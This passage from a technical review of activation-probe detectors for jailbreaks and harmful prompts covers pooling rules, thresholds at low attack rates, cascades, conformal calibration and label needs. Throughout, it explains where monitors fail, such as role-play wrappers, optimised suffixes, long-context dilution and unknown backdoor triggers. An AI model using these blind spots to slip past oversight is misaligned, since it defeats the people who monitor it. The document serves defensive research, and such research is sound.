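| Harmless XSTest questions | 23.0% | 32.5% | 36.0% |

Lowering the threshold would catch more wrapped requests, but the probes already flag a quarter to a third of the XSTest prompts. Larger probes did not solve the problem either. The original probes first reduce the activation to 64 numbers. Raising that to 1,024 improved detection by 6 points on Llama and by less than 1 point on Mistral, but reduced it by 8 points on OLMo3.

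The wrapper changes the last activation in ways the probe was never trained to detect. Doda computed the average difference between the activations of missed jailbreaks and those of harmless training prompts. Only 2% to 4% of its squared length lay in directions that affect the probe's score.

A likely reason is that the model uses the last token's activation to choose its next word. If a script instructs the model to open its answer in character, that activation may hold more about the character than about the request 200 tokens earlier. Attention can bring information about the request to the last token, but not necessarily in a form the probe can use.

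Doda ran the same probe on earlier tokens, and it gave high scores at the harmful request in all 279 missed jailbreaks where the request could be located. But the probe gives a high score to some token in almost any prompt, so this is weaker evidence than it sounds. Taking the highest score over all tokens flagged 100% of both the jailbreaks and the XSTest prompts. On Llama, XSTest prompts averaged 0.229 at the last token and 0.998 at the highest-scoring token.

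Part of the problem is that the probe was trained only on last tokens. Sadeghi and Becker found a milder version of this problem in their truth and sentiment probes, whose AUROC fell by up to 0.10 when the direction was fitted at the last token but the score was the maximum over all tokens. A developer who wants to score every token should therefore fit the probe on every token.

Doda had more success with the order of the activations. This method compresses each token's activation to 64 numbers and fits two hidden Markov models, one to harmful training prompts and one to harmless ones. A hidden Markov model treats a sequence as moving between a few unobserved states, each with its own typical values. The score compares how well the two models explain the prompt:

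S = (1/n) [log p_harmful(z₁, …, z_n) − log p_harmless(z₁, …, z_n)]

where z_t is the compressed activation at token t. It caught 97% to 98% of the wrapped requests and flagged 6% to 15% of XSTest prompts, again without any jailbreaks in the training data. Doda presents it as a way to diagnose the failure, not as a finished detector, and did not test it against attackers who know about it.

### Asking the model to classify the prompt

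Another option is to change what the last token holds. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) append a short instruction to the user's message, telling the model to begin its response by classifying the input as malicious or benign. The probe reads the activation at the end of this instruction, before the model writes anything. The operator then discards the instruction and lets the model answer the original message. Since the model keeps its intermediate results for the message in memory, the only extra work is processing 29 more tokens.

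They tested linear probes on nine collections of malicious prompts, each time leaving the tested collection out of the training data. To find out which part of the instruction helps, they also tried an instruction that only tells the model to read carefully and another that asks it to classify the input as "A" or "B" without defining the letters. The table gives the average change, in percentage points, compared with no added text.

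| Added instruction | AUROC: Llama-3.1-8B | AUROC: Qwen3.5-9B | AUROC: Gemma-4-12B | TPR at 1% FPR: Llama | TPR at 1% FPR: Qwen | TPR at 1% FPR: Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read carefully | −0.4 | +0.8 | +0.6 | −9.1 | +4.7 | +17.3 |
| Classify as A or B | +3.6 | +1.2 | +2.7 | −8.4 | +4.2 | +17.6 |
| Classify as malicious or benign | +3.8 | +0.6 | +3.2 | +19.6 | +4.5 | +24.2 |

Meaningless labels improved the AUROC about as much as meaningful ones, so most of that gain comes from asking for a classification at all. The labels' meaning matters at a strict threshold. On Llama, meaningful labels raised the average share of attacks caught at a 1% false positive rate from 31% to 51%, while the meaningless labels "A" and "B" lowered it. David and Fomin are cautious about the size of this effect because results at a single strict threshold vary a lot.

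On Gemma, the added text seems to help by making the model's representations of different attacks more similar. Without it, difference-of-means directions computed separately for each source of attacks were almost unrelated, with an average cosine of 0.18. Classification instructions raised the average to 0.90. A direction computed from all but one source then separated the remaining source from harmless prompts with an AUROC of about 0.93, up from 0.74.

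This cannot be the whole explanation. Llama's probe improved slightly more than Gemma's, even though Llama's directions already carried over between sources with an AUROC of 0.93 before the researchers added anything. It also doesn't explain why an arbitrary choice between two letters should help. The method also improved probes that read every token in 110 of 120 combinations of probe, model and instruction.

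### Combining the scores of all tokens

Rules for combining tokens are called pooling, and there are many of them. *PoolBench* (2026) compares 19, including one that averages only the tokens in names of people, places and organisations. The most common ones for detectors start from a score for each token:

s_t = w · h_t + b

Mean pooling takes the average:

S = (1/n) Σ s_t

For a linear probe, averaging the token scores is the same as averaging the activations and scoring the result. Averaging fails when only a small part of the prompt is harmful, because the harmless tokens pull the average down.

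An exponential moving average keeps a running score that gives more weight to recent tokens, and the detector uses the highest value it reaches:

e_t = α s_t + (1 − α) e_(t−1), with e₀ = 0
S = max over t of e_t

Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic proposed this for long prompts and set α to 0.5. The current token then gets half the weight in the running score, the one before it a quarter, and so on. Because the last few tokens carry most of the weight, one or two odd ones can trigger a false alarm.

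Softmax pooling is a weighted average that favours high-scoring tokens:

S = Σ p_t s_t, where p_t = exp(s_t/φ) / Σ_j exp(s_j/φ)

The constant φ, called the temperature, sets how strongly the weighted average favours high-scoring tokens. A very high temperature gives the mean and a very low one gives the maximum. At temperatures in between, the rest of a long prompt can still outweigh a short harmful passage, because each token's weight is a share of a total that grows with the prompt.

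Attention pooling learns the weights separately. One vector, q, determines how much each token counts, and another, v, determines its score:

S = Σ a_t (v · h_t), where a_t = exp(q · h_t) / Σ_j exp(q · h_j)

A probe can have several such pairs of vectors, called heads, and add up their results. The weights must still sum to 1, so attention pooling has the same weakness in prompts much longer than those it was trained on. It takes little compute, however. Kramár and colleagues show that the probe can update two running sums as each token arrives, without going back over earlier tokens.

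The maximum of rolling means averages the scores in every window of T consecutive tokens and takes the highest average:

S = max over i of (1/T)(s_i + s_(i+1) + … + s_(i+T−1))

Text outside a window doesn't affect that window's average, so it can't dilute a harmful sentence inside it. Scoring by window can miss an attack spread thinly over a long conversation, and it can flag a harmless prompt because one passage looks suspicious.

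Finally, a hard maximum uses only the highest-scoring token. Google's version, called MultiMax, does this for each of H heads and adds the results:

S = Σ_h max over t of (v_h · h_t)

This removes dilution completely, but a single stray token can determine a head's entire contribution.

### One harmful sentence in 10,000 tokens

Suppose a detector flags any prompt with a score above 0. A user pastes in 10,000 tokens of source code. Every token scores −2, except for a 20-token sentence in the middle that asks for malware, whose tokens each score 4. The mean is

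(9,980 × (−2) + 20 × 4) / 10,000 = −1.988

Without the malware request it would be −2, so the sentence has almost no effect. The highest average over a window of 10 tokens is 4, the same as if the user had sent the sentence alone.

A harmless prompt of the same length might contain one token, perhaps the word "exploit" in a comment, that scores 6, while every other token scores −2. The table compares the two prompts using invented token scores.

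| Pooling rule | Prompt with harmful sentence | Harmless prompt with one odd token |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | −2.00 | −2.00 |
| Mean | −1.99 | −2.00 |
| Softmax, temperature 5 | −1.96 | −2.00 |
| Softmax, temperature 1 | 0.68 | −0.16 |
| Exponential moving average, α = 0.5 | 4.00 | 2.00 |
| Maximum of 10-token means | 4.00 | −1.20 |
| Hard maximum | 4.00 | 6.00 |

Only low-temperature softmax and the windowed maximum classify both prompts correctly, and the windowed maximum does so by a much wider margin.

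The score from attention pooling depends on the weights the probe has learned to give tokens. Suppose it gives each harmful token 100 times the weight of an ordinary one. In a 500-token prompt, the 20 harmful tokens would receive 81% of the total weight, for a score of 2.84. In the 10,000-token prompt, they would receive 17%, for a score of −1.00. A probe that detects a harmful sentence in a short prompt can therefore miss the same sentence in a long one.

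Maximum rules have the opposite problem, because longer harmless prompts are more likely to trigger a false alarm. If each window of harmless text independently has a one-in-a-million chance of scoring above the threshold, the chance of a false alarm across m windows is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^m. That is 1% for a prompt with 10,000 windows and 63% for one with a million.

### Google's tests on Gemini

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested these rules on detecting requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, with prompts of up to about a million tokens. Cybersecurity experts collected and labelled the short attack prompts, along with harmless security questions that resemble them, such as how the 2017 Equifax breach worked.

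The team deliberately made the test data different from the training data. The probes trained mostly on short prompts, with only 41 multi-turn attacks, in which a conversation becomes malicious over several messages. The training data contained no long prompts, no known jailbreaks and no attacks written by an automated red team. For the long tests, the team combined a request with whole code repositories, placing it at the beginning, at the end or just before the last repository. The long harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

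The weighted error in the last column combines nine test sets and counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. All figures are percentages.

| Detector | Long harmless prompts flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Known jailbreaks missed | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 0.5 | 13.69 | 99.13 | 70.48 | 6.18 |
| Linear probe, exponential moving average | 13.55 | 11.37 | 1.73 | 2.95 | 8.63 |
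| Attention probe | 0.0 | 9.98 | 87.88 | 2.40 | 3.53 |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 1.17 | 9.40 | 1.34 | 3.33 | 2.38 |
| MultiMax | 7.76 | 15.31 | 0.4 | 5.17 | 5.35 |
| Rolling attention | 1.23 | 8.58 | 3.03 | 2.41 | 2.64 |
| AlphaEvolve | 1.72 | 9.74 | 4.76 | 11.28 | 2.53 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to classify the prompt | 0.7 | 8.58 | 6.06 | 8.74 | 2.04 |

The mean-pooled probe missed nearly every attack in long prompts, as the arithmetic above suggests. It also missed most known jailbreaks, possibly because many of them add text around the request. The ordinary attention probe did well on those jailbreaks but failed on long prompts.

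Training on long prompts fixed the attention probe's failures but multiplied the training cost by 22. The activations no longer fit in the memory of Google's accelerator chips, so the team had to build a system to move them in and out during training. This gave the team good reason to look for designs that could generalise from short prompts to long ones.

MultiMax caught almost all long attacks but flagged nearly 8% of long harmless prompts. A version with twenty heads flagged 82% of those harmless prompts. The team chose a compromise, rolling attention, for further experiments. It applies attention pooling within each window of ten tokens and takes the highest result, so distant text cannot dilute an attack and a single token has less influence than under a hard maximum.

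The researchers also used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and keeps the versions that score best. It tried about 2,500 probe designs and arrived at the idea behind MultiMax on its own. Its final design uses the highest and lowest values across the prompt. The comparison slightly favours this design because the search used some long prompts to choose between candidates.

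These probes did better than Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which had a weighted error of 3.71%, but not better than Flash. When a probe handled the clear cases and passed about 8% of prompts to Flash, the combination had a lower error than either alone. Another setting of the combination had a lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. But the uncertainty is large, and the intervals for most settings overlap.

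No probe was reliable on every kind of attack. Rolling attention missed 26% of multi-turn attacks and 42% of the red team's prompts, which hid each request inside a story. Flash missed 14% and 21%, respectively. The exponential moving average missed only 5% of multi-turn attacks, but it flagged 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security.

Kramár and colleagues say that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the detector. They also note that they did not test probes that read every layer, that they studied only inputs and not the model's answers, and that their error bars are too wide to recommend one design. They expect ordinary attention probes to be the best choice when prompts in use resemble the training prompts. On twelve public datasets with no shift between training and test prompts, the attention probe did about as well as the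 AlphaEvolve designs.

### When the whole conversation matters

McKenzie and colleagues reached almost the opposite conclusion about pooling, but their probes detect high-stakes conversations, in which a model's answer could have serious consequences. A legitimate request for medical advice counts as high-stakes, so these results do not measure how well a probe detects attacks.

One study trained probes to detect high-stakes conversations, using about 8,000 conversations written by GPT-4o, and tested them on six outside datasets, including medical records, requests for harmful help and conversations about mental health. Attention, softmax and mean pooling performed best, with only small differences between them. Last-token probes consistently did badly. Taking the hard maximum or the maximum of 40-token means also worked less well, except on medical data, where particular words may have been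 enough to show that the stakes were high.

The probes' different targets probably explain most of the disagreement with Google's results. A single sentence can make a prompt a cyberattack, but McKenzie and colleagues argue that the stakes often depend on the whole conversation. Their probes wrongly flagged "I took my food delivery via the emergency exit", where one alarming word outweighed its context. None of their conversations exceeded 4,000 tokens, so dilution also had much less effect than in prompts of 900,000 tokens.

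Their best probes had an average AUROC above 0.91 but caught only 43% of high-stakes conversations at a 1% false positive rate. The best language model they tried caught 55%.

The ranking also depended on the amount of labelled data. Mean pooling did best with small training sets, and attention and softmax overtook it only with more examples. An attention probe has to learn how much weight to give each token as well as which features to detect. Even with more data, learned weights do not always improve results. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) tested probes on models' answers and found attention pooling consistently worse than mean pooling. In tests on a model the probe had not been trained on, the gap was widest for long answers, and giving both classes equal weight in training narrowed but did not close it.

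## Setting the threshold when harmful inputs are rare

Pooling produces one score per prompt, and the operator still has to choose the score at which the system blocks a prompt or sends it for review. When nearly all traffic is harmless, a threshold that wrongly flags only 1% of harmless prompts can produce far more false alarms than detections of real attacks.

### From a score to a decision

The usual method needs only calibration data, which are generic inputs that the developer has kept out of training. The developer picks an acceptable false positive rate α, scores the calibration prompts, and puts the threshold τ at their (1 − α) quantile:

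τ = Q_(1−α)(scores of the calibration prompts)

With 1,000 calibration prompts and α = 1%, τ is the 990th-lowest score, so ten calibration prompts score above it. The detector flags any later prompt that scores above τ.

Low FPR targets need a lot of calibration data. With 200 calibration prompts, only two lie above a 1% threshold, so a few odd prompts can move the threshold a long way. *ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect on a phishing email classifier, using a slightly more cautious version of the quantile rule. With a 1% target and 100 legitimate emails for calibration, the actual FPR averaged 0.6%, with a standard deviation of 0.6 percentage points. With 1,000 emails, the standard deviation fell to 0.2 points.

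A fixed cutoff does not replace calibration, because a probe's output does not show how many harmless prompts score as high. This is true even of an output of 0.9, which looks like a 90% probability of harm. The probe in *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) wrongly flagged 3.7% of harmless prompts at a cutoff of 0.9.

A developer who has labelled attacks can also weigh missed attacks against false alarms. Kramár and colleagues weighted false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks, then chose the threshold with the lowest weighted error on validation data. These weights apply to error rates, so the relative weight of each individual error depends on how common attacks are. If one prompt in 10,000 were an attack, one missed attack would count as much as about 1,000 false alarms.

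### A million prompts

Suppose a service receives a million prompts, of which 100 are anomalous, and its probe has a TPR of 40% and an FPR of 1%. The probe catches 40 of the anomalous prompts. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 generic prompts, or 9,999 false alarms, so only one flagged prompt in 251 is anomalous.

The share of flagged prompts that are anomalous is the detector's precision. If π is the share of all prompts that are anomalous, then

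precision = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

The same probe looks very different as π falls:

| Share of prompts that are anomalous | Precision at TPR 40%, FPR 1% |
|---|---|
| 50% | 97.6% |
| 5% | 67.8% |
| 1% | 28.8% |
| 0.1% | 3.8% |
| 0.01% | 0.4% |

The first row corresponds to a test set with equal numbers of attacks and harmless prompts, and the last row to the imaginary service. The service would need an FPR of 0.004%, or one generic prompt in 25,000, for half of its alarms to be real at the same TPR. It would then need at least 25,000 calibration prompts to have even one above the threshold.

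Stefan Axelsson described this problem for network intrusion detectors in 2000. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, argues that cybersecurity still lacks a clear idea of how low a false alarm rate has to be. The same problem affects language models used as judges. In *Unknown Unknowns* (2026), GPT-4.1 screened other models' behaviour for hidden intentions, and its precision dropped sharply when the share of positive cases fell from 50% to 5%.

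The impact of 9,999 false alarms depends on what the system does with flagged prompts. Logging them takes few resources. Blocking them means refusing 9,999 legitimate requests to stop 40 attacks, and human review means someone has to read them all.

### Why AUROC can mislead

AUROC is also the average TPR over every possible FPR from 0 to 100%. FPRs below 1% make up only a hundredth of that range, so a detector that catches nothing at those rates can still have an AUROC of up to 0.99. In the example, even an FPR of 1% produced far too many false alarms, so nearly all of the AUROC comes from thresholds that the operator could not use.

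Ordinary score distributions show a milder version of this. If the scores of both classes follow normal distributions with equal spread, an AUROC of 0.95 corresponds to a TPR of 50% at a 1% FPR, 22% at 0.1% and 8% at 0.01%. The TPR can be lower on real data if the scores for one kind of attack cluster just below the threshold.

In *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, Akinrele and Gowda (2026) evaluated ranking separately from blocking decisions. They compared several kinds of text classifier, and the best one varied with the type of test data.

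### Letting a larger model decide

A two-stage cascade makes the low-FPR requirement easier to meet. The probe scores every prompt, a larger model examines the ones the probe flags, and the system acts only if both agree. If the two stages make their errors independently, their rates multiply, as *Agentic Security* (2026) explains:

TPR = TPR₁ × TPR₂ and FPR = FPR₁ × FPR₂

In the million-prompt example, the operator could lower the probe's threshold until its TPR is 70% and its FPR is 5%. Suppose the larger model has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 0.1%.

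| Set-up (invented rates) | Attacks caught, of 100 | False alarms | Prompts the larger model reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe alone, strict threshold | 40 | 9,999 | 0 |
| Larger model alone | 90 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Cascade, looser probe threshold | 63 | 50 | 50,065 |

The cascade catches more attacks than the strict probe, and more than half of its alarms are real. Its probe can flag a few percent of ordinary traffic, rather than needing a tiny FPR, as long as it lets few attacks through. Since the probe uses almost no compute, the percentage of ordinary traffic it flags largely determines how much compute the cascade needs.

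However, the second stage can't catch an attack that the first has let through. *Escalate or Close* (2026) tested this with attacks on web servers, using first stages that needed little compute and forwarded the most suspicious 20% of requests. In one test, the training data contained no examples of path traversal, an attack that reaches files outside the folders a server is meant to share. The second-stage model flagged 99% of these attacks on its own, but the cascade flagged only 19% when its first stage was a simple n-gram text model. A rule-based first stage, built without attack data, kept the figure at 97%, but it caught only 29% of recent attempts to bypass a login.

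The multiplication also fails when both stages make the same mistakes. The shopkeeper's question about shoplifting methods may trigger a false alarm from the larger model as well as the probe. If the larger model also flagged 10% of the probe's false alarms instead of 0.1%, the cascade in the table would produce 5,000 false alarms. *Agentic Security* warns against building both stages from the same model with different prompts, because they then tend to fail on the same inputs. An operator should measure the second stage's FPR on prompts the probe has flagged, since its FPR on random traffic may be much lower.

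A weak second stage can also remove most of the true alarms. Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations*, tested linear probes on models that read both images and text. On the small model SmolVLM2, a probe alone caught 34.9% of unsafe cases in one benchmark, with an FPR of 2.4%. Requiring the same model, prompted with a safety policy, to confirm each flag cut the FPR to zero but also cut the TPR to 4.2%. The model caught only 10.1% of the unsafe cases on its own, so it was unreliable for checking the probe's flags.

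Some cascades use the larger model only for uncertain cases. Kramár and colleagues set two thresholds on the probe score. They pass prompts below the lower one, flag those above the upper one, and send the rest to the larger model. McKenzie and colleagues instead send the prompts closest to the median probe score and average the two detectors' scores. That rule suits test sets with many positive cases, but when only one prompt in 10,000 is an attack, the prompts near the median are almost all ordinary, and the larger model would be used on those.

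Both designs also rely on missed attacks getting uncertain scores, which may not happen. *Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) set thresholds for three text-based prompt-injection detectors at the 99% quantile of scores on harmless inputs and kept them fixed while the type of attack changed. The detectors missed between 1% and 97% of attacks, and the average attack probability they gave the missed ones was at most 1%. Such attacks would fall below the lower threshold and never reach the larger model.

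Calibration error, a standard check of the scores, measures how far predicted probabilities are from observed frequencies. When harmless prompts greatly outnumber attacks, the attacks that a detector confidently scores as harmless hardly affect the overall error. For one detector, the error was 0.06 on all prompts together but 0.91 on the attacks alone.

### A probe on real users' prompts

Tehabsim and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on thresholds for activation probes in *Beyond AUROC*. They extended the Llama-2 test described earlier to Llama-3, Mistral and Vicuna chat models, and compared the linear probe with three other detectors that use a model's internals and one that uses only the text. The twelve jailbreak families included translation into Zulu, persuasive rewording and optimised suffixes.

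The probe is a logistic regression trained on 1,600 prompts. The malicious half came from standard collections of harmful requests. Tehabsim and colleagues chose the probe's layer by cross-validation on the training prompts, without using any of the test attacks.

They first set the threshold to give a 5% FPR on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions. On ToxicChat, a collection of real users' prompts, this threshold flagged 12% to 20% of harmless prompts. They then set new thresholds on separate harmless prompts from ToxicChat. All figures in this table are for the linear probe, and detection rates are averages over the twelve families.

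| Linear probe | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.950 | 0.938 | 0.881 | 0.889 |
| FPR on ToxicChat, threshold set for 5% on Dolly | 19.8% | 12.4% | 16.6% | 16.4% |
| Attacks caught with that threshold | 95.4% | 88.0% | 76.5% | 76.5% |
| Attacks caught, threshold set for 5% on ToxicChat | 70.5% | 68.3% | 50.6% | 40.3% |
| Attacks caught, threshold set for 1% on ToxicChat | 36.3% | 41.6% | 28.6% | 18.8% |

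The probe reaches the high detection rates in the third row only by exceeding the false-positive budget. When the threshold keeps false positives on real prompts to at most 1%, the probe misses most attacks on every model.

The Dolly threshold was too low because Dolly prompts receive lower scores than real users' prompts. The probe had also been trained on other Dolly prompts as examples of harmless text, which may have widened the difference. With only 200 calibration prompts, chance could explain some of the excess false positives, but Tehabsim and colleagues calculate that chance alone would rarely push the FPR above about 9%. Thresholds transferred more reliably between ToxicChat and WildChat, another collection of real conversations, than from Dolly to either.

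The probe also failed completely in some cases, which the averages don't show. One family, simple adaptive attacks (SAA), puts the request in a fixed template and adds an optimised string of characters. At a 1% FPR, the probe caught none of these prompts on any of the four models, even on Mistral, where its AUROC was 0.968. On Llama-3 it ranked them badly, with an AUROC of 0.586. A much simpler detector, which flags text that a language model assigns low probability, caught every SAA prompt at the same FPR on three of the four models, although it was much worse than the probe across the twelve families overall.

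A new threshold can't fix the ranking failure. Zhang and colleagues found the same limit when they moved image-safety probes between two benchmarks. Thresholds set for a 5% FPR on the first benchmark flagged up to 79.5% of harmless cases on the second. Resetting them on the second benchmark's harmless cases brought the FPR back to about 5%, but the probes then caught only 6% to 14% of unsafe cases, compared with 34% to 89% for probes trained on that benchmark. Even choosing the threshold using the test labels raised the maximum from 14% to only 15%.

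Tehabsim and colleagues used published attacks and did not let attackers adapt to the detectors. Several families were small, one with 19 prompts, and each family counts equally in the averages. A different selection of attacks would probably change the exact percentages, but the gap between AUROC and detection at 1% was large on all four models.

### Changing the labelled examples in MTK

Tehabsim and colleagues also tested how a detector's labelled examples affect what it catches. They ran this test on MTK, the detector from *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, not on the linear probe.

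MTK keeps the same 1,600 labelled prompts as a reference bank. At each layer it sorts them by distance from the new prompt and finds the k nearest benign examples. It then computes their average rank in the whole list:

r = (k + 1)/2 + (1/k) Σ m_j

where m_j is the number of malicious examples that are closer than the j-th benign one. An outlier detector then checks whether the sequence of ranks across layers looks unusual for a harmless prompt.

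MTK also missed most SAA prompts at an FPR near 5%. On Llama-3, it detected 0.2% of them at a 5% FPR, despite an AUROC of 0.918. On Llama-2, raising the actual FPR from 5.4% to 7.6% increased SAA detection from 11% to 100%, because the remaining SAA prompts had scores just below the original threshold.

The researchers then replaced 200 of the 800 malicious examples with prompts built like SAA attacks, none of which appeared in the test set. As a control, they instead replaced the same 200 with more ordinary harmful requests. Each time, they refitted the outlier detector and reset the threshold to give a 5% FPR. The table gives MTK's detection rates, averaged over three reference banks.

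| Model | SAA: original bank | SAA: control | SAA: SAA-like examples | Other families: original bank | Other families: control | Other families: SAA-like examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 4.0% | 0.0% | 70.6% | 61.0% | 55.5% | 56.4% |
| Llama-3 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 100% | 78.5% | 78.9% | 72.7% |
| Mistral | 43.8% | 35.7% | 32.4% | 47.2% | 41.7% | 9.5% |
| Vicuna | 1.1% | 0.9% | 100% | 56.3% | 55.9% | 49.2% |

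On Llama-3 and Vicuna, the SAA-like examples raised detection of SAA from almost zero to 100% but reduced average detection of the other eleven families by 6 to 7 percentage points. The control had almost no effect on either model. On Llama-2, the control reduced detection of the other families as much as the SAA-like examples did, so those examples probably didn't cause the loss. On Mistral, the SAA-like examples made detection worse for SAA and much worse for the other families.

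Tehabsim and colleagues did not repeat the swap with a linear probe, which uses its labels differently, by fitting a direction to them. Their result therefore doesn't establish that a probe would face the same trade-off, but it is a reason to retest every attack family after adding labels for one of them.

### What conformal calibration guarantees

Conformal calibration is a version of the quantile rule that comes with a proof. It compares a new prompt x with n generic calibration prompts and computes

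p(x) = (1 + number of calibration prompts that score at least as high as x) / (n + 1)

The detector flags x if p(x) ≤ α. With 999 calibration prompts and α = 1%, it flags x only if at most nine of them score at least as high as x, which puts x among the top ten of all 1,000 prompts. If x is a generic prompt from the same source as the calibration prompts, it is equally likely to take any rank, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 1%.

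The proof requires the calibration prompts and x to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. It doesn't require normally distributed scores or a useful probe. A probe with random weights would satisfy the guarantee, but if it scored attacks no higher than harmless prompts, it would catch at most about 1% of attacks. The guarantee holds on average over possible calibration sets, so the FPR for a particular set can exceed α.

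This guarantee covers only harmless inputs, so it still holds when an unseen attack appears but breaks when harmless traffic changes. For that case, Bista and colleagues bound the FPR by α + ε, where ε is the total variation distance between the old and new harmless traffic, the largest difference in the probability that the two assign to any event. When they calibrated a phishing classifier on one collection of legitimate emails and tested it on another, the FPR was 2.1% against a target of 1%. The probe calibrated on Dolly failed for a similar reason.

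An operator might prefer a guarantee that few attacks get through. The same argument can provide one if the developer calibrates on labelled attacks and sets the threshold low enough to flag at least 95% of further attacks from the same source. The guarantee does not cover attacks from a new source, because they are not exchangeable with the calibration attacks. Labelled attacks can become outdated within months. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) trained a text classifier on one month of jailbreaks, and the share it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months.

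Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, try to detect when this has happened. They define a source as one attack method applied to one model, and calibrate separately on attacks from each known source. For each new prompt, they measure how far its activations lie from each source's typical activations and convert the distance into a conformal p-value. A low p-value against one source is weak evidence of an unseen source, since the prompt may come from another known one. Their main detector, Persist-3, averages the evidence against each source over the last ten prompts. It raises an alarm only if those prompts fit even the best-matching source poorly three times in a row.

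The tests covered eleven attack methods and four models, leaving one method out each time. Persist-3 detected the switch to the unseen method in 46% of streams, and a version that accumulates evidence over the whole stream detected it in 65%. Neither raised a false alarm in 1,835 streams from a single known source.

Detection was hardest when the new attack's activations resembled those of a known one. The correlation between detection and distance from the nearest known source was 0.98 across the eleven methods. If a new source produces the same distribution of p-values as a known one, no detector that uses only these p-values can tell them apart, however many prompts it processes. An existing probe may still miss a new attack that closely resembles a known one, because the probe may score activations along a different direction.

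In a replay of recorded attacks on Llama-2, adding one of these monitors to MTK raised the share of otherwise successful jailbreaks that were stopped from 40% to between 47% and 50%, assuming that escalating a prompt prevents the harmful answer. But the streams contained only attack prompts. In the million-prompt example, an operator would have to find the 100 attacks among 999,900 ordinary requests before using such a monitor to check whether they were new.

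## How many labelled anomalies a probe needs

A supervised probe learns from labelled attacks, so a developer has to find and label attacks among ordinary requests before fitting one. This is Zhong and Raghunathan's main objection to supervised probes. They argue that DiffMean, logistic regression and small networks all need substantial anomalous data, which is usually unknown and rare.

The objection that supervised probes need labelled anomalies is not based on a measurement of how much data a probe needs. It also combines three separate problems: anomalies are rare in traffic, they are expensive to label, and sometimes nobody knows what they look like.

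### Rare, expensive or unknown

If one prompt in 10,000 is anomalous, a developer who samples traffic at random must read about 10 million prompts to find 1,000 anomalies. At ten seconds per prompt, that is almost 28,000 hours, or about 14 years of full-time work.

An existing detector can shorten the search. The looser probe in the earlier cascade example, with a TPR of 70% and an FPR of 5%, flags about 715 prompts for every anomaly it catches, so reviewers would read about 715,000 prompts instead of 10 million. But their collection would contain none of the attacks that the probe misses, which are the most important examples for training a new probe.

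Labels for successful jailbreaks cost more than labels for harmful requests, because someone also has to grade the model's answer.

Reviewers also make mistakes, and these matter more when anomalies are rare. Suppose 10 million prompts include 1,000 anomalies, and reviewers recognise all of them but wrongly mark one generic prompt in 1,000 as anomalous. They would then mark about 10,000 generic prompts as anomalies, ten times the number of real ones.

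A developer with enough money can overcome the rarity of harmful requests and the cost of labelling them by paying people to write them. This doesn't work for a backdoor with a secret trigger phrase, because the writers don't know the phrase. Zhong and Raghunathan are mainly concerned with backdoors. They counted more than 3,000 modified versions of Llama-2-7B available for download in July 2025, and note that developers often release a model without its full training data. Someone who downloads a model with a backdoor may not see a prompt containing the trigger until an attacker uses one. Their objection that probes need labelled anomalies is therefore much stronger for backdoors than for harmful requests, since researchers have already collected thousands of harmful requests.

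### What each extra anomaly adds

For DiffMean, a short calculation shows how the number of anomalies limits accuracy. The average of n independent activations has covariance Σ/n, where Σ is the covariance within the class. DiffMean subtracts one class average from the other, and the errors of the two averages are independent, so their covariances add. If both classes have the same Σ, the error in the direction w has covariance

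Σ (1/n_anomalous + 1/n_generic)

With ten examples of each class, the factor in brackets is 0.2. A million generic examples would reduce it to 0.1, but no amount of generic data could reduce it further. To halve it again, the developer needs ten more anomalies.

Suppose activations have 4,096 independent coordinates, each with a variance of 1 within a class, and the two true averages are 4 apart. Generic data is unlimited, so the error comes only from the n anomalies. Each coordinate of w then has an error variance of 1/n, and the squared length of the whole error is about 4,096/n. Nearly all of this error is perpendicular to the true direction, so the cosine between the estimated direction and the true one is about

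4 / √(16 + 4,096/n)

The probe's separation is 4 times this cosine, and the earlier formulas for normal distributions give the AUROC and TPR. The last column shows the TPR when the developer has only as many generic examples as anomalies.

| Labelled anomalies | Cosine with true direction | AUROC | TPR at 1% FPR | TPR at 1% FPR, equal classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.19 | 0.708 | 6% | 4% |
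| 100 | 0.53 | 0.933 | 42% | 24% |
| 1,000 | 0.89 | 0.994 | 89% | 82% |
| 10,000 | 0.99 | 0.997 | 95% | 94% |

A probe trained on 100 labelled anomalies scores well on AUROC but misses more than half of attacks at a 1% false positive rate. Increasing the number of anomalies to 1,000 more than doubles the true positive rate. Adding another 9,000 helps little, because even a probe using the true direction detects only 95% of attacks.

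The number of anomalies needed to estimate the probe's direction to a given accuracy is proportional to the number of dimensions and inversely proportional to the squared distance between the average normal and average anomalous activations. If that distance were 8 instead of 4, a quarter as many anomalies would be enough.

Real activations vary in far fewer effective dimensions than 4,096, because many coordinates are correlated. The table therefore shows the trend, not the numbers to expect in practice. If all the variation in the example were confined to 100 directions, including the one that separates the classes, ten anomalies would give a TPR of 79% instead of 6%.

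The calculation also assumes that the anomalies are independent, which a hundred rewrites of one role-play script are not. If the deviations of any two examples from the class average have a correlation of ρ, then n examples reduce the error only as much as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, a hundred examples are worth about two.
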